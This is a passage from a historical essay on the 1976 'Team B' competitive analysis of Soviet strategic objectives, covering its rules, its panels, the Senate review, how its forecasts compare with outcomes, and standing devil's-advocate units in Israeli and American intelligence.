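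Colby's officials prepared to brief the board on 4 December. Their notes, in the CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975), describe a more pessimistic outlook than the year before, with a growing threat to America's land-based missiles. The estimate was therefore becoming gloomier before any outside team had started work. But the agencies kept their main reassurance, that the Soviets almost certainly could not prevent devastating retaliation at any time in the next ten years.

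This did not satisfy the board. A committee of three members, Robert Galvin, Teller and John Foster, found weaknesses in the 1975 estimate too, and in April 1976 the board asked again for a competitive analysis. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby.

The committee's paper alarmed George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates. In a memorandum to colleagues, the CIA's *PFIAB Study* (1976), he picked out passages that he thought revealed the committee's real aims. In one, the committee wrote that whether a particular technical judgment was correct mattered less than whether the estimate showed a busy decision maker the range of possible threats. In another, it listed support for budget requests in Congress among the purposes of an estimate. Carver concluded that some members wanted a list of everything unpleasant the Soviets might do, with no judgment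 of how likely each thing was. He thought a president with such a list would feel obliged to prepare for the worst case every time and would be "at the mercy of technical shamans", unable to tell which of them to believe.

Carver's objection applies to any leader who hears rival experts and cannot check either of them. But he thought some of the board's ideas were well worth trying, and that a flat refusal would make the agencies look defensive. He met Galvin in Chicago on 12 May, and two weeks later he sent him draft rules for an experiment, written as a letter for the board to sign. Bush approved the draft the same day with a handwritten "[L]et her fly!!" An official who distrusted the board's motives had thus drafted the rules, though the board got a say in choosing the people.

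### The rules of the experiment

Leo Cherne, who had succeeded Anderson as chairman, signed the letter. The rules in Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* amount to the following procedure:

1. The agencies, which the letter calls the "A Team", write the 1976 estimate in the usual way and present their own disagreements clearly.
2. The Director of Central Intelligence chooses three issues after consulting the president's national security adviser. He then chooses a B Team for each issue after consulting the board's committee.
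3. Each B Team sees all the information the government has on its issue, and writes its own draft on the same timetable as the A Team.
4. The two sides exchange drafts and meet to defend their evidence and reasoning.
5. Each side may revise its draft, and then comments in writing on the other's.
6. The heads of the agencies discuss the whole package. The Director issues the estimate, and sends selected readers a separate volume containing the B Team papers and both sets of comments.
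7. A panel of senior officials who use intelligence, civilian and military, reviews the experiment.

Cherne wrote twice that the discussions should not aim at compromise or consensus. Nobody would have to merge the rival cases, which the Solarium teams had been unable to do. The papers would stay separate, and the reader would compare them.

There were few other rules. Members of a B Team needed expert knowledge and a security clearance, and they must not have helped write the estimate. Cherne's letter does not require them to hold a range of views. It also does not specify who should decide between the two sides, since the final panel was to judge the experiment, not which side was right about the Soviet Union.

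### Three panels

"Team B" was three teams. One studied the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, another Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. The third became so much better known that "Team B" usually refers to it alone.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the objectives panel. His four associates were William Van Cleave, a professor; Daniel Graham and John Vogt, both retired generals; and Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The five advisers included Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Paul Nitze, once a candidate for Solarium's containment team. In the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel wrote that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.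 When the *Journal of Policy & Strategy* reprinted excerpts from the report in 2025 as a lesson for the present, its editors cut that sentence and kept the next one, in which the panel promised to be objective.

The panel's task had also become narrower. In his letter, Cherne wrote of generating possible alternative explanations from fragmentary evidence. Pipes and his colleagues described their mandate as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the agencies believed. They were not assigned to report evidence that Soviet objectives were less ambitious.

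The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) contains minutes of the panel's meetings. On 18 August Pipes told the members that the board had set no fixed definition of their mandate, and that this was perhaps just as well. They agreed to write a "lawyer's brief" and agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the idea that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. Staff ordered the panel's library of documents only after the meeting ended. The panel thus seems to have judged the estimate before reading these documents, though several members must have known earlier estimates from their years in government. A week later Pipes described the task more carefully, saying that the panel should first see whether the data allowed a different reading and, if so, make the strongest case for it.

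The Solarium teams had also worked like advocates, but each faced two other teams with their own cases. Pipes's panel faced the A Team, whose analysts came from civilian and military agencies that disagreed among themselves. Those analysts had to produce a text that most of them could accept. No one was assembling a case that the Soviets were more cautious than the agencies thought.

Members of the three panels met on 9 September to compare findings. Roland Herbst said his missile accuracy panel was mainly concerned with four new Soviet missiles, which it thought were designed to be highly accurate and had better guidance instruments than the official estimate allowed. But he admitted that nobody had data on the guidance systems of two of them, the SS-18 and SS-19. Charles Lerch and Jim Drake, from the air defence panel, thought that American bombers would have great difficulty getting through,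 and that perhaps 10 to 15% would succeed. They also volunteered some weaknesses in their case. Soviet exercises put less emphasis on low-altitude defence than the panel would have expected, although Lerch noted that such exercises were becoming more common. There was also more data than anyone could evaluate in the time.

### Give-and-take, and its absence

Once the B Teams had finished their first drafts, the two sides met formally three times. The main account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), which draws on the original documents and interviews with people from both sides. The committee found that the technical discussions were the most rewarding, with "mutual give-and-take" and a constructive contribution from the two technical panels. The discussions about objectives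 were more controversial and less conclusive. Pipes's panel offered useful criticism on some technical points, but neither side moved much on the broader issues.

The committee blamed this mainly on the choice of people. That is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. Like Pipes's panel, Herbst, Lerch and Drake thought the agencies were underestimating the Soviets, but they still had a productive argument with the official analysts.

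The kind of question also mattered. Two engineers who disagree about a missile's accuracy usually agree on what would settle it, such as better data on its guidance system. The objectives panel was arguing about what the evidence showed of Soviet intentions. On 8 September Vogt told his colleagues that nobody in the intelligence agencies disputed the figures on how heavily the Soviets were protecting their command posts. The panel took this construction as a sign that the Soviets meant to survive a nuclear war and win it. An analyst who saw it as a precaution would have accepted the same figures, so more data on the construction would not have helped either side persuade the other.

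Paul Warnke, quoted in the Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, took this point further. He wrote that, whatever outsiders might contribute on weapons, it should have been obvious that an "independent" analysis of objectives could not produce useful results. That seems too strong, because a president has to form some view of an adversary's intentions, and official analysts have no special access to them either. But the choice of panel members largely determines what a panel will conclude about intentions, so it needs more care than it would for a panel on missile guidance.

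The debate was also uneven, because the agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face what the Senate committee called "prestigious and articulate" authorities. George had warned against such an imbalance. The agencies created this one themselves, and the committee called it needless.

### The case against the estimates

The objectives panel argued that the agencies' analysts relied on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which showed what the Soviets were building but not why. "Soft" data, such as Soviet military writings and speeches to party audiences, might have explained why, but the panel thought analysts had neglected or misread it. It said they had instead explained Soviet behaviour by asking what Americans would do in the same position. The panel called this "mirror-imaging" and considered it perhaps the most serious flaw in the estimates.

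The panel accused the agencies of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Americans generally regarded it as mutual suicide, so they saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence. If the Soviets agreed, they would be content once they could retaliate reliably, would like to spend less on arms, and would build weapons mainly in response to American ones. The panel rejected both the assumption and these conclusions. In its reading of Soviet doctrine, being able to fight a nuclear war was part of deterring one. Soviet leaders seemed to have concluded that such a war could be won, and they wanted superiority in every branch of the armed forces. Even if they never fired a missile, superiority would weaken the American deterrent and leave them freer to use conventional forces and political pressure.

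The panel also objected that the agencies judged each Soviet programme separately. Each could look minor on its own, so the panel thought the agencies had missed the programmes' combined effect. Its report contains ten papers on subjects such as civil defence, mobile missiles, the Backfire bomber and anti-satellite tests. The panel warned of a threat that might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

The panel attributed Soviet caution to a realistic assessment of the "correlation of forces", a Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political strength. It expected the Soviets to become bolder if the balance shifted in their favour. This may have been true, but restrained Soviet behaviour then fitted the panel's theory as well as aggressive behaviour did, so an official analyst could not have rebutted the theory by pointing to Soviet restraint.

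The members did not always agree. In September Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt thought they would rather avoid war, and wanted forces strong enough to make the United States reluctant to use nuclear weapons in defence of territory. Jasper Welch, an Air Force general advising the panel, warned the others that they too had to watch for mirror-imaging. These differences were real but narrow, and no member is on record defending the agencies' general view.

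Staff who worked for the Director of Central Intelligence reviewed the report in February 1977, going back through the estimates since 1960. Their draft, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), is harsh about the panel's own estimate, which they found to be "asserted, not documented". But they accepted much of its criticism:

- **Mirror-imaging.** The staff upheld the general charge. Analysts had expected the Soviets to settle for rough equality in missiles, partly because they had not studied Soviet military writing closely enough. On some subjects, such as anti-submarine warfare, the staff found that analysts had discussed Soviet thinking properly and simply reached a different conclusion from the panel's.
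- **Unsupported comparisons.** The panel complained that the agencies slipped in judgments about how Soviet forces would fare against American ones without doing the analysis. In several recent estimates, the staff found reasonable support for about half of these judgments.
- **Political pressure.** The panel suspected that analysts played down the threat to suit the policy of détente. The staff rejected this. They traced the bad forecasts of the late 1960s to reasoning that had looked sound at the time.

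The staff had every reason to defend the agencies, so their concessions are more credible than their complaints. The concessions suggest that the panel was more useful for criticising other people's estimates than for producing its own. This fits the organisers' decision to choose sceptics, who were well placed to notice what the official analysts had taken for granted but had nobody on the panel to question their own assumptions.

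### What the Senate committee found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence assessed the procedure without trying to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. It approved of the basic idea, concluding that past estimates could have benefited from expertise outside the agencies and that the board had been justified in asking for outside criticism.

Its main complaint was that the objectives panel held the views of "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", so the outcome was "predetermined". It also found that the panel had spent much of its effort attacking much older estimates, although the board and the Director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Pipes and his colleagues had defended this choice in their report, arguing that some flaws persisted no matter who drafted the estimates and that only a long record could reveal them. They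 had also acknowledged that twelve weeks was too short and that the report suffered for it.

The minutes suggest that the board shared responsibility for the change of plan. In early September Pipes told Galvin, who was in charge of the experiment for the board, that his report would offer a new reading of the evidence and critique the agencies' methods. Galvin agreed to both purposes and added that the panel could look into political pressure on the estimates. The committee called the monitoring "fairly loose", which seems generous, since one of the sponsors was widening the assignment during the work.

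The committee observed that both the estimate and the B Team report focused mainly on military hardware, defined strategic power narrowly and gave little attention to the rest of the world. The board had framed the contest as a dispute about Soviet weapons and the intentions behind them, and both sides argued within that frame. Similarly, no Solarium team in 1953 argued for a smaller defence budget.

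Details of the results then leaked to the press several times, against the express instructions of Bush and Cherne, and in what the committee called "garbled and one-sided form". Nobody established who was responsible. The panel had hoped for a wider audience. At a meeting on 2 December, Pipes said he would urge the board to distribute the report as widely as possible, and he raised the possibility of publishing articles or using the Freedom of Information Act. But Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would be used to discredit the panel's work. The discussion does not show that any member leaked anything.

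The leaks did more harm because the private contest had no clear judge. Solarium had ended with Eisenhower telling the teams what he thought, but the Team B papers were finished in December 1976, after Ford had lost the election. His successor, Jimmy Carter, soon abolished the advisory board. A CIA list from the last stage of the experiment still shows the panel of senior officials as a step to be completed. Newspaper readers therefore learned of the dispute at about the same time as the officials it was meant for, and without the A Team's written comments, which the rules had provided for as a counterweight.

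### Hart and Moynihan on a one-sided panel

Two members of the committee's subcommittee drew opposite conclusions from its findings. Gary Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He argued that the board had considered the estimates deficient because it disagreed with their conclusions. The usual process already allowed for dissent, since any agency could object to all or part of an estimate, and the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. Hart thought that bringing in outsiders with known opinions had intimidated analysts with more balanced views. He thought worst-case analysis had its uses, but that the Director owed the president a judgment of what was likely to happen.

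Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, replied that the panel's slant was hardly surprising. Its main purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He offered a parallel from the other side of politics. Around 1960 many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, which turned out not to exist. If someone had set up a Team B in 1962 to study that mistake, Moynihan wrote, it might well have consisted of people who had doubted the gap. He thought official committees tend to seek consensus and get comfortable with their own arguments, and that competitive analysis is meant to make them face the difficulties.

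The documents partly support Hart's view of the board's motives. Carver had read the committee's paper in much the same way in May 1976, before there was any result to object to. But Hart's word "camouflage" does not fit the two technical panels, which the Senate committee praised, or Anderson's original proposal to have the agencies argue both sides.

Moynihan's defence works well for a panel of critics, but it depends on the earlier estimates having erred in one direction, which was much of what the two sides disputed. A sponsor who is sure of the direction of an error can reasonably appoint people who lean the other way, but one who is unsure needs a mixed panel or a second panel with the opposite leaning. The objectives panel also went beyond criticism and gave its own account of what the Soviets wanted. Readers who had seen the introduction could allow for the panel's slant, but people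 who learned of the account from the newspapers had not seen the introduction.

### Effects on the 1976 estimate

In late December 1976 the *New York Times* published the claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee said this was incorrect. The agencies had begun work on the 1976 estimate before the B Teams existed, and the trend towards a darker view of the Soviet threat had started even earlier. Pipes's panel itself acknowledged that the estimates had become more realistic over the previous two years. The Director's staff found that the agencies' view of the threat had changed slowly during the 1970s, and attributed this to constant reappraisal of the evidence.

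The same staff did attribute the renewed study of Soviet military writing partly to outside pressure, from James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, and Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for comparing American and Soviet forces. The board had also been pressing the agencies since August 1975. It cannot be shown that the 1976 contest added much to that pressure. The contest's clearest result was procedural. Early in 1977 the Director told the board that any estimate comparing Soviet with American forces would have to label the comparison and give its basis, which was almost exactly what Pipes's panel had asked for.

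The Senate committee wanted the agencies to keep using competing estimates and outside critics. It recommended that each group of critics be broadly representative, and that whoever commissioned it supervise it more strictly. It also wanted a collegial group within the agencies to replace the individual officers who managed the estimates. It said authors should set out their disagreements openly, along with the assumptions and evidence behind each view, and point out where they had changed their minds since the last estimate. The committee added that policymakers "must define the questions, not the answers".

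The objectives panel's own recommendations overlap with the committee's more than the quarrel would suggest. The panel also wanted regular outside challenges, perhaps every second year, with new members each time. It proposed that every major estimate include a review of how earlier ones had turned out, written by people who had not worked on them. The two disagreed about how much control there should be over the outside teams. Under the panel's plan, an outside team's report would go straight to the president and the secretaries of state and defence, and no one could review or revise it first. The committee wanted closer supervision because it had seen what happened when supervision was loose.

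Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, thought the committee had avoided the main issue, because nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate.

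## Was Team B right, and does that settle whether the method works?

Wallop's complaint raises the problem of how to judge a contest between advisers. A reviewer can look at its procedure, asking whether the panels were balanced, well informed and properly supervised, or at its outcome, asking whether their conclusions turned out to be true. When the Senate committee reported in February 1978, nobody could fully judge the outcome, because Team B's forecasts ran into the mid-1980s.

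### Procedure, accuracy and prediction

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence made a procedural argument, roughly that evidence about Soviet objectives is often conflicting and ambiguous, so the group weighing it needs to be balanced. By this reasoning, a panel with only one perspective is less useful than a mixed one, whichever side is right about the Soviet Union, because it is unbalanced and its conclusion is predictable.

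This reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a panel would have reached the same conclusion whatever documents it read, the conclusion is evidence about the panel, not about the Soviet Union. The panel's individual arguments may still be good, and the committee called some of them valid. But judging a criticism of an estimate to be valid requires some view of the facts, so the committee had not kept to its own standard. Wallop noticed this and objected that a committee that declines to rule openly on the facts often does so indirectly.

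Wallop argued that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. Nobody can assess accuracy without deciding what is true, and the committee had declined to decide. He concluded that it could not assess quality, let alone suggest improvements. His premise is reasonable for a single estimate, although an estimate can also be accurate because it is vague. In 1970 the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have between 1,350 and 2,100 intercontinental missiles. The actual figure, 1,601, fell within that range, but the range was too wide to be of much use.

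Wallop's conclusion about improvements does not follow. Improvements affect how officials will produce future estimates, on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. A process can be judged faulty without knowing the right answer, just as a court would dismiss a jury made up of the defendant's relatives without first finding out whether the defendant was guilty.

Pipes (1986) took Wallop's side in *Team B*, an article for the magazine *Commentary*. He complained that critics had asked about the panel's motives but never about whether the Soviet Union was really seeking nuclear superiority. He compared the panel to a physician who diagnoses a terminal illness. No sensible person accuses the physician of ill will, though one might doubt the diagnosis and ask for a second opinion. But a patient who cannot read the scan would want to know if the hospital had chosen this physician for taking a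 gloomy view. Leaders are in the patient's position because, when they must decide, they cannot know which estimate will prove accurate. How each estimate was produced is among the few things they can check.

Moynihan also wanted to look at results, but over a longer period. He expected people who disliked an estimate to call its authors biased, so he put little weight on such complaints. He proposed instead to judge an institutional arrangement, or a line of argument, by how well it had "predicted and explained recent events". By that test, he thought the official estimates of the previous dozen years had mostly failed, while Team B's report might lead to better predictions.

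Moynihan's standard is more useful than Wallop's, because a reviewer can apply it to a method of producing estimates as well as to a single estimate. But explaining events is easier than predicting them. Team B explained a military build-up that had already happened, and its sponsors had picked members who already had an explanation. Few of its predictions could be checked by 1978.

### The errors that prompted the contest

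Moynihan and Wallop had good evidence that the estimates had once been too low. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the declassified estimates with what the Soviet Union built. Garthoff is not neutral, since he had worked on estimates in the 1950s and on the American delegation to the arms talks that Team B's members distrusted. But many of his figures come from the estimates themselves and from the CIA's 1989 review of them.

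In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Their long-range forecasts were too low every year from 1963 to 1968, mainly because analysts thought the Soviets would stop once they had enough missiles to deter an attack. Team B attributed such errors to mirror-imaging, but that explanation does not fit this case well. As Garthoff points out, the United States also wanted deterrence and had chosen to build more than 1,000 missiles. An analyst who assumed that the Soviets would do the same would have come closer.

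At other times the agencies overestimated Soviet forces. In December 1957 they thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number was four. The CIA's 1989 review found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets were modernising their strategic forces. Of 17 new or improved weapons, the agencies expected 10 too early and one too late. They expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but it arrived in 1988.

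This weakens Moynihan's defence of a one-sided panel, which depended on the sponsors knowing in which direction the estimates were wrong. They did know this about the estimates of the 1960s. But the estimates of 1974 and 1975, which they called complacent, already overstated the pace of Soviet modernisation, though the agencies were still underestimating the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the early 1970s.

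### Team B's forecasts

The panel only had to determine whether a more threatening view was reasonable, and a reasonable view can still be false. But the panel also made its own forecasts, and readers can use Garthoff's account to check several of them against the text of Team B's report.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, with the ability to reach the United States if refuelled | The Soviets had 235 by 1984 and used them for missions around Europe and Asia |
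| Mobile missiles | Work on the intercontinental SS-16 would continue "apace", and the Soviets could convert the shorter-range SS-20 to match it | The Soviets deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
| Missile defence | Mobile equipment, combined with existing air defences, could produce a significant capability | The Soviets fielded no mobile system |
| Military spending | The civilian economy had not constrained strategic forces and was unlikely to do so | Spending grew by about 2% a year after 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases |
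| Overall balance | Within ten years the Soviets might expect enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly | By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament |

The official estimates were also wrong about Soviet defence spending. Until 1982 the CIA thought it was growing by 4 to 5% a year, which was too high. Team B had attacked the estimates for suggesting that economic difficulties might limit the build-up, so following its advice on this point would have made them less accurate.

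The panel argued its case on the Backfire with some care and listed the contrary evidence that the bomber was meant for nearby targets. The Soviets had few tanker aircraft, rarely practised refuelling, flew short missions and had not based the aircraft for attacks on America. But every Backfire anyone had seen was equipped for refuelling, and the Soviets were also building the Fencer, which was better suited to targets in Europe. The panel wondered why they would need so many of both. Garthoff thinks Americans kept misreading the Backfire because they were preoccupied with attacks on their own country and could not see how much the Soviets worried about threats closer to home. If so, Team B engaged in the same mirror-imaging it had found in the official estimates.

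Garthoff is too harsh in concluding that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. Team B pointed out, for example, that the agencies had expected the Soviet force of almost 900 medium bombers and tankers to shrink to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but 650 remained in 1976. It blamed mirror-imaging for the habit of treating such aircraft separately from intercontinental forces. Garthoff describes very similar mistakes and says the critics of mirror-imaging missed them.

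Whether Team B was right about missile accuracy depends on the year in which it is judged. Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than the agencies had expected, and they raised their accuracy figures close to Team B's. They now expected the Soviets to be able to threaten the Minuteman force, the 1,000 missiles that made up most of America's land-based deterrent, by 1980 or 1981. A reviewer who applied Wallop's standard in 1980 would have declared Team B the winner. By early 1984 the agencies had decided that the new figures were too high, and their next estimate delayed the expected threat to Minuteman by ten years. The Senate committee had praised the discussions of the separate B Team on missile accuracy, but that team seems to have leaned the same way as the objectives panel, so good procedure apparently did not prevent this.

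Soviet doctrine is the hardest subject to settle, partly because Team B made two claims about it. One was that the Soviet military prepared to fight a nuclear war and come out ahead. Pipes supports this with Soviet military journals, which covered how to win wars but contained little about mutual deterrence. Howard Stoertz, who had run the official estimate, replied to Pipes in a letter to *Commentary*. He thought some of the B Teams' views were quite extreme, but agreed that later estimates were better because analysts paid more attention to doctrine, and gave the B Teams some of the credit.

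The other claim was that Soviet leaders thought they could win such a war, or soon would be able to. The official 1976 estimate gave three views on this. Its main text said the Soviets were striving to end up better off than the United States if war came, but not whether they thought this realistic. The State Department doubted that Soviet leaders saw victory as a practical aim, while the armed services thought they considered it attainable. Garthoff finds no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they had such an advantage, though he accepts that nobody can fully resolve the question. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the West. The alarm peaked in late 1983, at the end of the period when Team B had thought the Soviet threat might be greatest.

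Pipes believed that later American policy vindicated the panel. He cited the estimates after 1976, which he thought better in every respect, and PD-59, the 1980 directive in which the Carter administration shifted its nuclear targeting from civilian to political and military targets. Both suggest that officials in Washington had come to agree with Team B, but neither is evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. Some of the estimates Pipes admired also overstated missile accuracy.

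Critics have also examined the panel's influence. In "Team B: The trillion dollar experiment", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993, Anne Cahn and John Prados asked whether the outside experts had contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. Pipes would accept much of this with pride. He links President Reagan's defence policy to the ideas of Team B and of the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group that shared them. Garthoff thinks the direct effect on the estimates was small. Both could be right, since a leaked report can change public debate without changing the official view. A panel's influence doesn't show whether its conclusions were correct, though it makes any errors more harmful.

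The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B on grounds other than its forecasts, crediting it with exposing mirror-imaging and other bad habits that still affect American assessments. A critic can correctly identify a bad habit and then make a bad forecast, as Team B often did.

### The missing anti-submarine system

American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviets could not find them. In 1975 the agencies judged that the Soviets had little potential for detecting and tracking them in the open ocean over the next ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet research into methods that did not rely on sound, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic effects or the disturbance it leaves in the water. Nobody had seen a working system, which Team B found "difficult to understand" after so much spending. It suggested that the Soviets might already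 have deployed one or more systems without the Americans knowing.

This inference is backwards. Seeing no system cannot raise the chance that a country has one, because an observer is never more likely to see nothing in a country with a system than in a country without one. Imagine 100 countries that have spent as much as the Soviet Union, and suppose that 50 of them have deployed a system and half of those systems escape notice. An observer will see a system in 25 countries and nothing in the other 75, of which 25 have a hidden system. If the observer sees nothing in a country, the chance that it has a system therefore falls from 50% to 33%. If every system escaped notice, the chance would stay at 50%.

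Team B had a valid point. If American intelligence was poor at spotting such systems, its failure to find one was weak evidence, and the agencies needed better grounds for such a firm forecast. The panel said this too, insisting that the probability of Soviet success was not zero. But the weakness of that evidence did not show that the threat existed. If finding a system would have alarmed the panel and finding none also alarmed it, no result could have reassured it. According to Garthoff, the threat did not arise.

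### What a single contest can prove

Team B's forecasts mostly overstated the danger, as one would expect given the Senate committee's complaint about the choice of members. But the forecasts came from one group with one theory of Soviet behaviour, so they are closer to a single test than to a dozen. A single test is little evidence of whether competitive analysis works as a method.

Suppose a one-sided panel always says that the threat is greater than the official estimate, and this is true for half of all questions. A balanced panel studies the evidence and is right 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 15% chance that only the one-sided panel is right on a given question (0.5 × 0.3), a 35% chance that only the balanced panel is right, and a 50% chance that both are right or both are wrong. A reviewer who judges the panels on one question will therefore prefer the worse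 panel about one time in seven, and will be unable to tell which is better half the time. Over 50 questions, the balanced panel would average 35 correct answers and the one-sided panel 25. The one-sided panel would then match or beat the balanced one only about one time in 40.

Something similar happened with the US Air Force's intelligence staff, who usually gave higher figures for Soviet missiles than the other agencies. In June 1961 they thought the Soviets might have 1,150 intercontinental missiles by mid-1965, but the actual number was about 209. In 1964 they expected 600 to 900 by 1970, which was too low but closer than the figure the other agencies had agreed on. A reviewer who looked at only one of these forecasts would have either credited the Air Force with insight or ignored it from then on, depending on the year.

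### What a better test would need

To test the method properly, a government would have to run many contests, with panels of different kinds answering the same questions from the same evidence. Each panel would record a probability for each answer, to be scored later. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one panel had given an 80% chance that the Soviets would have more than 400 Backfires by 1984, and another had given 30%. They did not, so the panels would have scored 0.64 and 0.09. Averaged over many questions, Brier scores penalise both overconfidence and vagueness.

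Team B's report could not be scored this way because it relied on words such as "perhaps" and "may well". The official estimates were better suited to scoring, at least for weapons, because they forecast the same kinds of numbers and dates year after year, so the CIA could check its forecasts for 17 weapons in 1989. The Senate committee had wanted estimates to point out findings that made earlier findings false, which would have supplied part of the necessary record.

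Secrecy delays checks on whether a panel was right, at least by outsiders. When Pipes defended the panel in 1986, its report was still classified, so he could describe it only in general terms. *Intentions and Capabilities* (CIA, 1996), the agency's published collection of these documents, dates the release of 80 estimates of Soviet strategic forces to November 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

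Advice about what to do is harder to score than a forecast, because a government follows one course and never finds out where the others would have led. Eisenhower did not adopt rollback, so nobody can compare its results with those of containment. Experiments on AI debate avoid this problem by using questions whose answers the researchers already know, but a president choosing a strategy has no known answer to check the advice against.

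Threat estimates share some of this difficulty because governments act on them. Garthoff criticises American analysts for treating Soviet intentions as fixed when American policy partly shaped them. A defender of Team B could therefore say that American rearmament in the 1980s deterred the direct challenges the panel feared, and no evidence can rule this out. The same defence does not work for spending, because Soviet leaders had already slowed the growth of their military budget when Team B finished its report in December 1976, years before the American build-up could have influenced them.

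## Devil's advocates and standing red teams

Project Solarium and Team B each lasted a few months. Some governments have instead made dissent a permanent job for a devil's advocate or a red team. Permanent critics already have security clearances and know where the files are. They can object to an assessment on the day it appears and learn from their own mistakes. They can also look for errors that nobody suspects yet, whereas Team B came about only because the president's advisory board already thought the estimates were wrong.

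But permanence also changes how critics and their colleagues treat each other. Pipes could offend the CIA's analysts and go back to Harvard, whereas permanent critics need the same analysts to share their drafts next month, and depend on the organisation they criticise for staff, money and promotion. Readers also get used to permanent critics, and a minister who receives an objection to every assessment may stop reading the objections.

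### Israel's review unit

The best-known permanent critic is a small unit in Aman, the military intelligence directorate that is Israel's main intelligence agency. Aman failed to foresee the attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. Its officers had relied on a fixed view of Arab intentions, later called "the Concept", which ruled out an all-out assault. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended that Aman set up a devil's advocate. Israelis call the unit *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "on the contrary".

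Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes how the unit worked in the 2000s. Its officers were experienced, known for unusual thinking and respected by the analysts. They criticised the analysts' papers and wrote opposing papers. Their memos went straight to the director of military intelligence and all the major decision makers. The officers also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considered unlikely. Kaplan, in *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role*, adds that the unit could obtain any intelligence it needed and that officials had to consider its reports.

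Yosef Kuperwasser had led the division whose papers the unit criticised, so he knew its work well, but he also had an interest in showing that his organisation welcomed dissent. Under another of its safeguards, any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions, and senior officers did not criticise those who did. Kuperwasser acknowledges that analysts seldom wrote these memos and suggests that the official assessment may already have included their views. Some analysts may also have doubted that dissent was as safe as their superiors said.

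INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review by Kobi Michael (2024), describes a later history of the unit that discusses the friction more openly. David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza wrote the book with access to Aman's internal documents. The unit was originally meant to shock and unsettle the analysts, but this damaged personal relations over time. Analysts who felt attacked could leave the critics out of their discussions, and the critics then knew too little to object in time. The book recommends a middle course between confrontation and dialogue.

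Analysts often wrote vaguely or mixed several arguments together, so the critics also had to work out what the analysts were claiming before they could attack it. The unit was tiny compared with the organisation it reviewed, and the gap widened as the volume of data grew. Attempts to set up similar units in Israel's other two intelligence agencies, Mossad and Shin Bet, failed.

The book proposes judging the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over interpretations and state their assumptions, rather than by whether its own assessments prove right. This is fair to critics who have to argue against the official view, because they will usually be wrong if that view is usually right. But the standard is also lenient, because a unit could meet it for decades without preventing a single surprise.

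### From Colby's proposal to the Red Cell

American intelligence had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and its leaders considered the same remedy, as Marchio (2023) describes in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*. Three weeks after the war began, William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies needed an automatic challenge to the consensus. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, who later joined Team B, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts and asked Colby how to make the role permanent.

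Colby's staff spent most of the year on a study, based mainly on interviews with current and former intelligence managers. Most of the managers disliked the idea and thought analysts should argue out their differences while drafting a paper, before any outsider saw it. One complained that a devil's advocate takes increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is role-play. Another asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an objection that the agencies had no reason to believe. George Carver, who would draft the rules for Team B two years later, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are.

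Richard Shryock, whose office had produced the study, defended a more modest version. He thought a challenger should help analysts notice what they had overlooked, and did not need to send the president a rival opinion. Someone who knew no more than the analysts could do this, provided that person did not share their preconceptions or spend all day reading the latest reports.

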